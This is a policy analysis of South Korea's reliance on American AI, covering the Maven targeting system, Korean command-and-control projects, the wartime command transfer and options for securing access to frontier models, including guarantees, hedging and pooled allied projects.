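The US military's main AI platform for choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir. It takes in images and signals from satellites, drones and radar, marks possible threats on a digital map and helps officers decide what to strike and with which weapon. It can also propose operational plans and work out the fuel and ammunition they need, according to Asia Today's *이란전쟁 초반 美수천 표적, AI가 골랐다*, which cites the Japanese newspaper Mainichi. Palantir says a person makes the final decision to kill.

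Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to give Maven permanent funding, and that every American regional command was using it by then. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, but the estimate applies Palantir's claimed growth rate to an earlier figure of 20,000.

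Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to the experts at The Korea Times roundtable. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent much longer on each target, since many work at once, but the pace explains the concern, which Asia Today also raises, that human approval could become a formality.

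Vice Admiral James Morley said in March that NATO was rolling out Maven across its commands, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. This suggests Washington may be more willing to share Maven with Seoul than the roundtable's participants thought, who considered it as unlikely as sharing the F-22 fighter. South Korea could therefore reasonably ask to buy it. But Washington could sell Maven and still hold back its best intelligence, which would leave the software with much less information to analyse.

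### What South Korean forces run themselves

The defence ministry has 361 billion won for AI in 2027, about 8% of the science ministry's funding for its frontier programme. 유 (2026) reported in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* that security rules and worries about who controls the data limit the military's use of foreign AI, which gives Korean firms an opportunity.

The AI that the South Korean army uses every day does paperwork. Its Arvis system, which entered service in 2026, runs on the army's internal network and drafts documents and safety notices. According to UA.News' *South Korean army unveils Arvis AI system for first time*, the army says Arvis cuts a set of weekly tasks from 700 minutes to 21.

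Battlefield AI is at an earlier stage. In an October exercise at Yangpyeong, drones found simulated enemy positions, an AI system recommended weapons, and a battalion commander gave the order to fire. The army plans to expand its trials of mixed human and robot units to company size in 2027 and battalion size in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (2026).

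The larger project is the Korean joint command and control system (KCCS), which would connect the networks of the army, navy and air force and use AI to analyse the battlefield and plan operations. It has a budget of about 300 billion won ($216 million) over three phases. Naver Cloud and the arms maker Hanwha Systems are the preferred bidders for an AI platform that KCCS may use, according to VietnamPlus' *Hàn Quốc xây dựng hệ thống chỉ huy liên quân*. The Korea Times' *KT, Army Training and Doctrine Command partner on next-gen battlefield system* (2026) reported that the army's version was still a research project in late November, when the telecoms company KT agreed to advise on it.

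Samsung SDS is developing another system, K-TITAN, modelled on a Palantir ground station that the US Army uses. A senior Korean officer told Asia Today, in *방산 매각했던 삼성... ‘K-방산의 두뇌’로 돌아온다*, that K-TITAN would cut the time between detecting and striking a target from tens of minutes to seconds. For now, that is a target used to sell the system. The article says K-TITAN is hard to build because the military strictly separates its internal and external networks and each service stores data in its own format.

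Buying from a Korean company does not always remove the dependence on American AI. LIG D&A, a missile and radar maker, is combining Palantir's software with its own to build a command platform that it hopes to supply to Korean forces, according to 박's *LIG D&A “팔란티어와 AI 무인체계 공동 개발…연내 완료”*. It plans to run the platform on a Korean government cloud. If Washington ordered a cutoff, the software there should keep working for a while, as Nvidia chips in a Korean data centre would, but Palantir could stop sending updates and engineers.

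South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes defence, and when CSIS examined the country's rules in 2025, it found no clear legal basis elsewhere for military uses of AI.

### What they would need from Washington in a war

South Korea has had five military spy satellites since late 2025, but it relies on American satellites for the earliest warning of missile launches and on the United States for much of its other intelligence. Speed is especially important in Korea because North Korean guns near the border can fire at the Seoul region and return to their tunnels within minutes. If American forces find those guns with Maven and Korean artillery is closest, the guns' location has to pass from the American network to the Korean one before they are back in their tunnels.

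On 18 November Jin Yong-sung, chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for AI-powered command systems that work with American ones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, U.S. meet to iron out joint all-domain operations*. General Xavier Brunson, who commands American forces in Korea, wants "attribute-based access control", in which software checks a user's clearance, role and mission and releases data automatically, instead of an officer approving each request. Target data would reach a Korean battery much faster. But whoever writes the access rules could also restrict what Koreans see by editing a line, perhaps without anyone on the Korean side noticing at first.

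### The transfer of wartime command

Since 1994 South Korea has controlled its own forces in peacetime. In a war, an American four-star general would lead the Combined Forces Command, which directs the troops that both countries assign to it. The allies agreed in 2007 to transfer wartime command, then postponed it, and in 2014 replaced the fixed date with three conditions, which VOA Korea's *미 전쟁부, 전작권 전환에 “합의된 조건 충족이 우선”* (2026) sets out:

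- South Korean forces have the main capabilities needed to lead the combined defence.
- The alliance can respond to North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles.
- The security situation in Korea and the region allows a stable transfer.

South Korea and the United States are testing a future Korean-led command in three stages. They passed the first in 2019 and finished the assessment for the second during this year's Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise, but have not announced a pass. The third has not yet taken place, and the two presidents will make the final decision.

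Seoul wants the OPCON transfer by 2028, while Brunson has suggested the first quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul sticks to existing agreement on OPCON transfer* (2026). On 1 December an American defence official declined to give VOA a date. The annual meeting where Seoul hoped to announce a target year has moved from the autumn to early 2027 because of scheduling issues, Bahk (2026) reported in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*. The two defence ministers are expected to meet in Washington later in December. Joseph Yun, a former acting American ambassador in Seoul, doubts that the transfer will happen under President Trump, according to The Korea Times' *OPCON transfer unlikely during Trump's term, ex-US diplomat says* (2026).

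South Korea and the United States have also begun informal talks on having two separate commands, an idea they adopted in 2007 and dropped in 2018, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026). Their choice of command structure affects how American AI would reach Korean troops.

| Arrangement | Who commands in a war | How Korean forces would get the output of American AI |
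|---|---|---|
| Today | An American general, with a Korean deputy | Through a headquarters that an American runs |
| Existing transfer plan | A Korean general, with an American deputy | Through a headquarters that a Korean runs, partly on American systems |
| Parallel commands | Each country commands its own forces, with the Americans in support | Across a link between two headquarters, on terms the allies would have to agree |

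If the United States and South Korea had parallel commands, Washington could withhold data or systems from Seoul without disrupting its own headquarters. Seoul would therefore need firmer data agreements or better systems of its own than it would under the existing plan.

Sung-han Kim, a former national security adviser, told the Korea Times roundtable that the military AI gap should be considered in the talks on transferring command. He wants South Korea to learn from its integration with American systems before it takes command. Lee Jun-seok, a National Assembly member, warned that North Korea might build an AI command system first, or get one from China or Russia. China's military is itself seeking decision-support systems, which Georgetown University researchers found among thousands of its procurement requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as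 a core military system*.

Kim Jung-sup, president of the Sejong Institute, a South Korean think tank, argues for moving away from an American-led command faster. Washington now describes its commitment to South Korea as "decisive but more limited", and he expects it to send mainly aircraft and ships in a crisis. His *Beyond sovereignty* (2026) concludes that keeping the American-led command while American involvement shrinks would make South Korea more vulnerable and mean Korean officers learn less about planning a war.

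How much the AI gap should matter depends on the standard South Korea has to meet. If it has to match Maven, the transfer may never happen, because the American system keeps improving. Brunson has called for new standards, citing North Korean missiles rather than AI, while Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* that South Korea's defence minister wants to keep the three agreed conditions as the framework. Those conditions concern whether a Korean general can lead a combined force that still includes Americans. A fairer test would be whether that general's headquarters can use American targeting data at full speed, and whether it can keep fighting, more slowly, if the data stops. The allies could test both in an exercise by switching off the American data halfway through.

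### When a developer and the Pentagon disagree

AI developers limit what customers may do with their models. Anthropic's published terms, for example, forbid using Claude to develop weapons, although the company has negotiated exceptions with some government customers. A South Korean ministry that wanted to use Claude for military planning would have to negotiate its own exception.

Limits on the use of American AI can also affect an ally through the American military. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. The company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from using Claude in military work. Anthropic sued, and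 in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

Asia Today reported in the spring that the American military was combining Palantir's software with Anthropic's AI in Maven. If the Pentagon replaced the model in a system that a combined headquarters used, Korean officers would have to learn where the new model makes mistakes, possibly during a crisis, without having had any say in the change. A Korean arms maker that sells to the US military could also have to stop using a banned model in that work.

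When an AI firm withdraws, the Pentagon can usually find another supplier. Google let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and the programme continued without it. An ally would have more trouble with an export order like the one in June, which covered foreigners wherever they worked. Unless it exempted allied officers, such an order could stop Korean officers in a combined headquarters from using a model that their American colleagues were still using.

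### A tighter alliance or an American veto?

CSIS argues that South Korea needs a certain level of AI and cyber defence to remain a useful partner, and that poor interoperability would weaken joint deterrence. Shared systems also give Washington a reason not to cut Seoul off. If American commanders in Korea relied on Korean sensors and artillery through one network, a cutoff would hurt them too.

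The dependence is lopsided, however, since American forces could fight without Korean software much more easily than Korean forces could without American software. Washington has also used intelligence as leverage. In March 2025, days after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky, it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, until Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Unlike Ukraine, South Korea is a treaty ally and hosts about 28,500 American troops. They would be under fire from the first day of a full-scale war, so an American president would have little reason to cut off intelligence to the Korean forces fighting beside them.

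An American veto is more plausible in a limited clash. After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong island in November 2010, killing four people, Seoul planned to retaliate with aircraft and artillery. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that he and other officials spent days on the telephone talking the South Koreans out of it. If Korean forces had depended on American software to find their targets, Washington could have withheld the data. Some South Koreans would welcome that restraint, since retaliation might have led to war.

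South Korea has the legal right to act alone in such a case, because it controls its forces in peacetime. Whether it could do so effectively depends on its own satellites, drones and command systems, and on how much it can shorten the tens of minutes that a strike now takes.

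## Which strategies are open to allies, and how do they compare?

An ally without a frontier developer can make itself hard to replace, commit to one great power, pool resources with other countries, or buy from several suppliers and keep a fallback. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls these strategies specialising, aligning, sharing and hedging. South Korea already does some of each, so its main decisions are where to invest next and which favours to ask of Washington.

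### The four paths

A country specialises by dominating one part of the supply chain, as the Dutch firm ASML does with the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House wants such countries to trade their position for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. It also warns them to protect their assets, and considers Britain's decision to let Google buy DeepMind for more than $500 million in 2014 a major strategic loss. South Korea has a similar position in memory chips but hasn't traded it for access to models.

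Aligning means committing to the United States or China in return for faster and cheaper access to the best technology. The ally suffers if the superpower's priorities change, and it may lose access to the other bloc's technology. Chatham House advises allies to put the terms in writing, keep engineers who can test and replace the foreign systems, and plan an exit.

*Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, argues that alignment is also a way for South Korea to gain bargaining power. It describes the government paying for Korean models while Korean companies tie themselves to American partners at as many stages as they can. Samsung supplies memory for Google's AI chips and works with Tesla on chips for cars and robots. Hyundai plans to build humanoid robots in Georgia from 2028. A country that contributes memory, manufacturing and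 robotics is harder to replace than one that sells a single part.

Draudt-Véjares and Lee published their article six weeks before Washington cut off Anthropic's models. South Korea's place in the supply chain did not protect it from the cutoff, but they had claimed only "potential future bargaining power". They also warned that if the United States pulled back from Asia, South Korea could be left without a reliable partner or trapped inside American systems.

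Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others jointly pay for large training runs, computing power and testing that none of them can afford alone, while each keeps control of its own applications. Because Chinese suppliers would win a contest on price, the countries would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

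The most practical part of the Brookings plan is for governments to commit some of their public purchasing to AI from the coalition. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1% of that would give suppliers €20 billion of orders a year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Korean and European firms could bid for public contracts in each other's markets. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against suppliers outside the coalition, so the governments would have to rely partly on security exceptions.

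Washington might well object to a coalition of allies. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that members of Pax Silica could not also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The target seems to have been a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, and Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover such a coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

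Hedging combines foreign systems from several sources with domestic ones where independence matters most. It requires skilled buyers, because each supplier's software, data formats and training make it a little harder for the customer to switch. It can also make every supplier's government suspicious. Ito, the Sakana AI co-founder, would keep the interpretation of defence intelligence and public-health data at home even when the models come from abroad.

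Woodward and Rogoyski have worked out a version of hedging in layers, with rough costs for a country that starts with little.

| Layer | What the government gets | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for ministries and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and law | Control of sensitive data and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
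| National models | Open-weight models retrained for the local language and priority sectors | Under $10 million each |
| Testing and people | Specialists who can judge, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

They also want each important organisation to have two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and one open-weight model on its own machines. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly told US security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

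Woodward and Rogoyski don't claim that this makes a country equal to the leaders. A country can sort security alerts and decide which patches to install first without the best model, but an attacker with a better one would still have an advantage. They therefore want governments to negotiate for access as well.

### How four governments have fared

| Government | Main path | What it has committed | Result so far |
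|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Hedging | Noetra, a model project with 44 investors and a planned 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | First broad model due around fiscal 2028 |
| Britain | Specialising in AI testing, with some public computing | £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030 | Public AI capacity up from about 2 to 21 exaflops in a year; early tests of American models |
| European Union | Sharing | Up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven gigafactories | Tender opened in July 2026; first site not expected before about mid-2028 |
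| United Arab Emirates | Aligning | About $148 billion in AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024 | A framework for a five-gigawatt campus and easier chip licences; limits on cooperation with China |

Japan is buying nearly three times as many chips as South Korea plans for its frontier project, and wants models for robots and factories as well as for text. But Noetra does not yet protect Japan from losing access to American models. When Washington cut off Mythos 5 in June, Japanese institutions lost access too. Japan's fallback will also run on Nvidia chips, so a future American rule could slow its next expansion.

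Britain's expertise lets its AI Security Institute test American models before release, but only while the developers and Washington allow it. A group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, with release due in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, a sixth of what South Korea's planned cluster would need.

Europe has the money to share but has been slow. In February 2025 the EU set a goal of €20 billion for gigafactories. It opened a tender 17 months later, offering up to €10 billion of public money and aiming to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors, according to Brookings. Companies have moved faster than governments. Canada's Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha made a deal in April 2026. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) presents the deal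 as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

The Emirates got the most from alignment because they had capital and energy to offer. They accepted American export conditions and limits on work with China in return for easier access to chips, but the June order made no exception for them. The same terms would hurt South Korea more, because China buys more South Korean exports than the United States does.

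### What an access guarantee would say

Woodward and Rogoyski ask for published criteria, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies, as countries already seek for energy and defence supplies. Woodward and Rogoyski don't draft the clauses, so the terms below illustrate what Seoul could request.

| Clause | Possible terms | Effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Washington consults Seoul 72 hours before it restricts a model, or within 24 hours afterwards in an emergency | Korean officials would not have spent the weekend verifying the facts |
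| Exemption for allies | Named bodies such as KISA keep access through vetted staff | KISA would have kept Mythos |
| Continuity for critical services | Hospitals, banks and power companies may use the previous model for 180 days | Little, because older models kept running |
| Return obligation | Seoul vets users, reports suspected theft within a day and stops transfers to countries of concern | Washington could have asked Seoul about SK Telecom before removing it |
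| Remedy | Written reasons and a joint review within 14 days | SK Telecom would have had a hearing |

The exemption matters most. A 30-day notice period would have been longer than the entire restriction on Fable 5, but no American government would leave a model running for a month if it believed hackers were misusing it. It could more easily agree to keep 50 vetted specialists at KISA connected while cutting off everyone else. Notice is more useful when Washington's concern develops slowly, for example over a company's foreign ownership.

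The hardest part for Seoul would be meeting its obligations in return. The closest precedent is the AUKUS defence partnership. In 2023 Congress allowed the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from many arms-export licences once their own controls were comparable to America's. Australia then made it a crime to pass controlled defence technology to most foreigners without a permit. The exemption took effect in September 2024 but excludes a list of technologies.

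South Korea could accept strict rules for the few organisations that use restricted models, but it should resist a promise that covers every company with business in China, because those companies make up much of its economy.

### Who could bind whom

A treaty or an act of Congress would bind the US government most firmly, though a later Congress could override either. The president could sign an executive agreement much faster, but a successor could drop it. Neither route looks likely soon for AI access. The 2025 technology agreement between the US and South Korea guarantees nothing, and South Korea's 2023 arrangement with the Pentagon on priority for defence orders is not legally binding.

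Seoul might do better to ask BIS, the US export-control bureau, to publish a licence exception for named allied security agencies. Anthropic or OpenAI could then keep serving those agencies during a restriction without a new licence application. Officials could still amend the exception quickly, as they did with the chip rules in November, but changing a published rule is harder than sending one company a letter.

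A developer can commit by contract to give notice of price increases, keep an old model available for a year and help customers move, but it can't promise to disobey an American order. If it let KISA run a licensed model on Korean computers, a US order could stop updates and technical support but would not switch off the copy already there. The US government would have to approve that arrangement, and the developer would have to trust KISA to keep the weights secure.

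Seoul, for its part, could bind Korean users through licences and criminal law, as Australia did.

### Why Seoul might not believe the promise

Washington can easily promise an ally access to American AI models, but in an emergency officials may see a security benefit in breaking that promise, and the ally would have few ways to punish them for it. Woodward and Rogoyski think this is why Europe built Galileo after decades of alliance with the United States. They consider AI guarantees even less credible than GPS ones, because private firms own the models and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

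Britain's experience in the early nuclear age is a harsher example. British and Canadian scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the next April, and in 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know of the agreement, passed a law that ended most of the sharing. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained close American cooperation in 1958. The promise failed because Roosevelt had made it privately and Congress had the power to undo it.

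Seoul could ask for an automatic penalty, though Washington would probably refuse. Seoul's promised investment in the United States includes up to $20 billion in cash a year, and a clause might let it delay an instalment while Washington withheld access from KISA.

Even an unenforceable guarantee would have some value, because it would give Seoul an official to call, criteria to cite and a list of people Washington had already vetted. British officials had an established relationship of that kind when the White House asked developers in September to withhold models from them, and Washington reversed itself within weeks.

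### Could allies build a model without the United States?

The economic argument for a pooled project is that a model costs the same to train whether one country or twenty will use it, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a group of "bridge powers" can therefore reach a level of AI capability together that none could reach alone. They say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A scholar at KAIST, a leading Korean science university, is one of the 30 or so signatories.

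The blueprint projects that the leading compute cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion and the leading training run $6.6 billion. In *The Moonshot*, an essay from the week of the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious project would cost about $500 billion over four years. That includes $275–300 billion for roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and their data centres, and $25 billion to buy out about half of the allies' existing AI firms. He says his figures could be well off, and that sceptics may read the essay as proof that the idea can't work.

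The gap is large because the first estimate covers the hardware for one cluster, while Leicht counts what a laboratory needs to stay competitive, including experiments, coding agents for its own staff and further training after the main run. If the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea split the cost in proportion to the size of their economies, South Korea would pay a little over 5%, or about $1.1 billion for the 2028 cluster and $26 billion for Leicht's project.

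Leicht's cost estimate looks closer to the truth. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came near the frontier with much less money, but allies can already get near it by downloading a Chinese model. They would need a pooled project to go further, which is what makes it expensive.

South Korea's share of Leicht's project would come to $6.6 billion a year, or nearly as much as the science ministry's entire AI budget for 2027. That equals about 0.35% of GDP. It would be worth paying if:

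chance of exclusion × chance the project works × yearly loss from exclusion > 0.35% of GDP

The table shows how likely a long exclusion from American models would have to be to justify the project, assuming the project has a 50% chance of producing a model as good as the leaders'. The losses are hypothetical.

| Loss to South Korea from exclusion, per year | Exclusion must be at least this likely |
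|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 70% |
| 3% of GDP | 23% |
| 5% of GDP | 14% |

The calculation leaves out the four-year wait for a model, which weakens the case for the project, and the value of the states' shares in a successful laboratory, which strengthens it. The project is worth taking seriously if one expects frontier AI to decide soon which economies and armies succeed, but not if one expects it to be just a useful office tool.

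### Control, weights and partners

Leicht would have researchers run the project like a private company, with offices in several cities. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it, and any member that left early would lose its investment. He thinks that penalty is necessary because Washington could offer one member a generous deal to leave. Brookings would require a supermajority for large spending decisions, so that no government could block the others.

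South Korea should care most about where the weights are stored. If the only copy were in France, South Korea would depend on France instead of the United States. Storing a copy in each member country would solve that problem but give thieves more targets.

Airbus is the favourite precedent for a joint project. It had funding, a company responsible for delivery, and airlines that placed firm orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a weaker precedent because its work has little military use.

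Allies have successfully pooled resources for smaller projects. Taylor and Tan (2025) report that the Swiss open-weight model Apertus serves users from computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia. This arrangement shares the cost of running a model but does little to help allies train a leading one, which is much harder.

South Korea may not want to join a larger project. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to start one, but doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably take part, because they depend on American security guarantees. Brookings is more hopeful and sees South Korea as one of the anchors, though it notes that Tokyo and Seoul have unresolved disputes over trust and technology transfer. Because it hosts American troops, South Korea has more reason than Canada to avoid a project that Washington opposes.

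### Could Washington lead the project?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, allies and AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. The training clusters would be in the United States under American security, and the US government would make the main decisions after consulting its partners.

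Belfield describes two ways to share the finished model. Partners could use it over the internet, but they would then be as exposed as the bank in Seoul is now. Or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country and monitor them, much as inspectors monitor nuclear fuel at a power station. South Korea would then keep a working model if the partnership broke down. But an American official would have to trust every holder to resist foreign spies, and Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels devised by the RAND Corporation.

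The F-35 programme shows the risk of being a junior partner. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey was left without any aircraft after spending about $1.4 billion. SK Telecom's removal from Project Glasswing was a similar but smaller case.

Washington also has less reason to invite partners than it did when Belfield was writing. He argued that allies could share costs too large for any company, but American firms have since raised the money themselves. Allies can now contribute mainly what those firms already buy from them, including Korean memory chips.

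### Four possible futures

| Strategy | Access stays open | Access stops for some weeks | Only favoured states get the best models, for years | Strong open-weight models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align, with a written guarantee | Best models at little extra cost | KISA keeps working if Washington honours the promise | Good if South Korea is a favoured state, poor otherwise | Of less use; the terms may restrict Chinese models |
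| Specialise in memory | High profits | No quick help | A reason to include South Korea, but no assurance | Profits continue, since open models need memory too |
| Share, without Washington | An expensive duplicate | No help until the model exists | Could match the leaders if it works | Most of the money buys little |
| Share, under Washington | Little that the market doesn't already sell | Helps if South Korea holds the weights | Good while South Korea remains a member | Of less use |
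| Hedge, with a domestic fallback | A small insurance premium | Ordinary work continues on weaker models | Adequate at first, then further behind each year | Strong models at low cost |

The strategies differ most in the third future. South Korea has some reason to expect to be among the favoured states, since the 2025 chip rule put it in the top tier. But the June exemption went only to American organisations, and a country's favoured status would not protect a company that Washington distrusts.

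In the fourth future, attackers get the same models as everyone else, so security depends more on how quickly hospitals and utilities install patches. Getting there may not be smooth either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights against such limits. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to download lawful copies now instead of relying on a website that could remove them.

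### The best combination for South Korea

I think South Korea should keep buying American models, build a fallback in layers and negotiate a narrow guarantee for KISA and a short list of critical operators. This strategy would work tolerably in all four futures. It is weakest in the third, where the fallback would lag further behind each year and the guarantee would matter most.

The fallback is cheap, at some 330 billion won ($250 million) in the first year, before electricity and most staff. That is 7% of what the state plans to invest in the frontier programme. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, four times the bare minimum for the bank in Seoul, so ten such installations for ministries, hospitals and utilities would need 640. At the 390 million won per chip in the government's frontier budget, those chips would cost about 250 billion won. Testing would add 50 billion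 won a year, and five specialised models would add about 34 billion. The government could spend less by reserving 640 of the 22,840 chips it has already ordered.

By the same formula, this spending is easily justified. A fallback that recovered only a quarter of a loss worth 1% of GDP would pay for itself if the yearly chance of exclusion were about 5%.

The 4.7 trillion won frontier programme is harder to justify as insurance alone. Its value depends mostly on whether Korean industry prefers its models to the free ones. Seoul could also offer Japan and Europe reciprocal access to public contracts and joint testing, which would cost little and give Washington little reason to complain.

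South Korea should stay out of a $500 billion project for now. Leicht's proposal would let hesitant countries join later at a higher price, and seeing how Washington behaves first is worth that price. Seoul would have good reason to reconsider if Washington kept KISA from the best models for a year after South Korea had met every American security condition.
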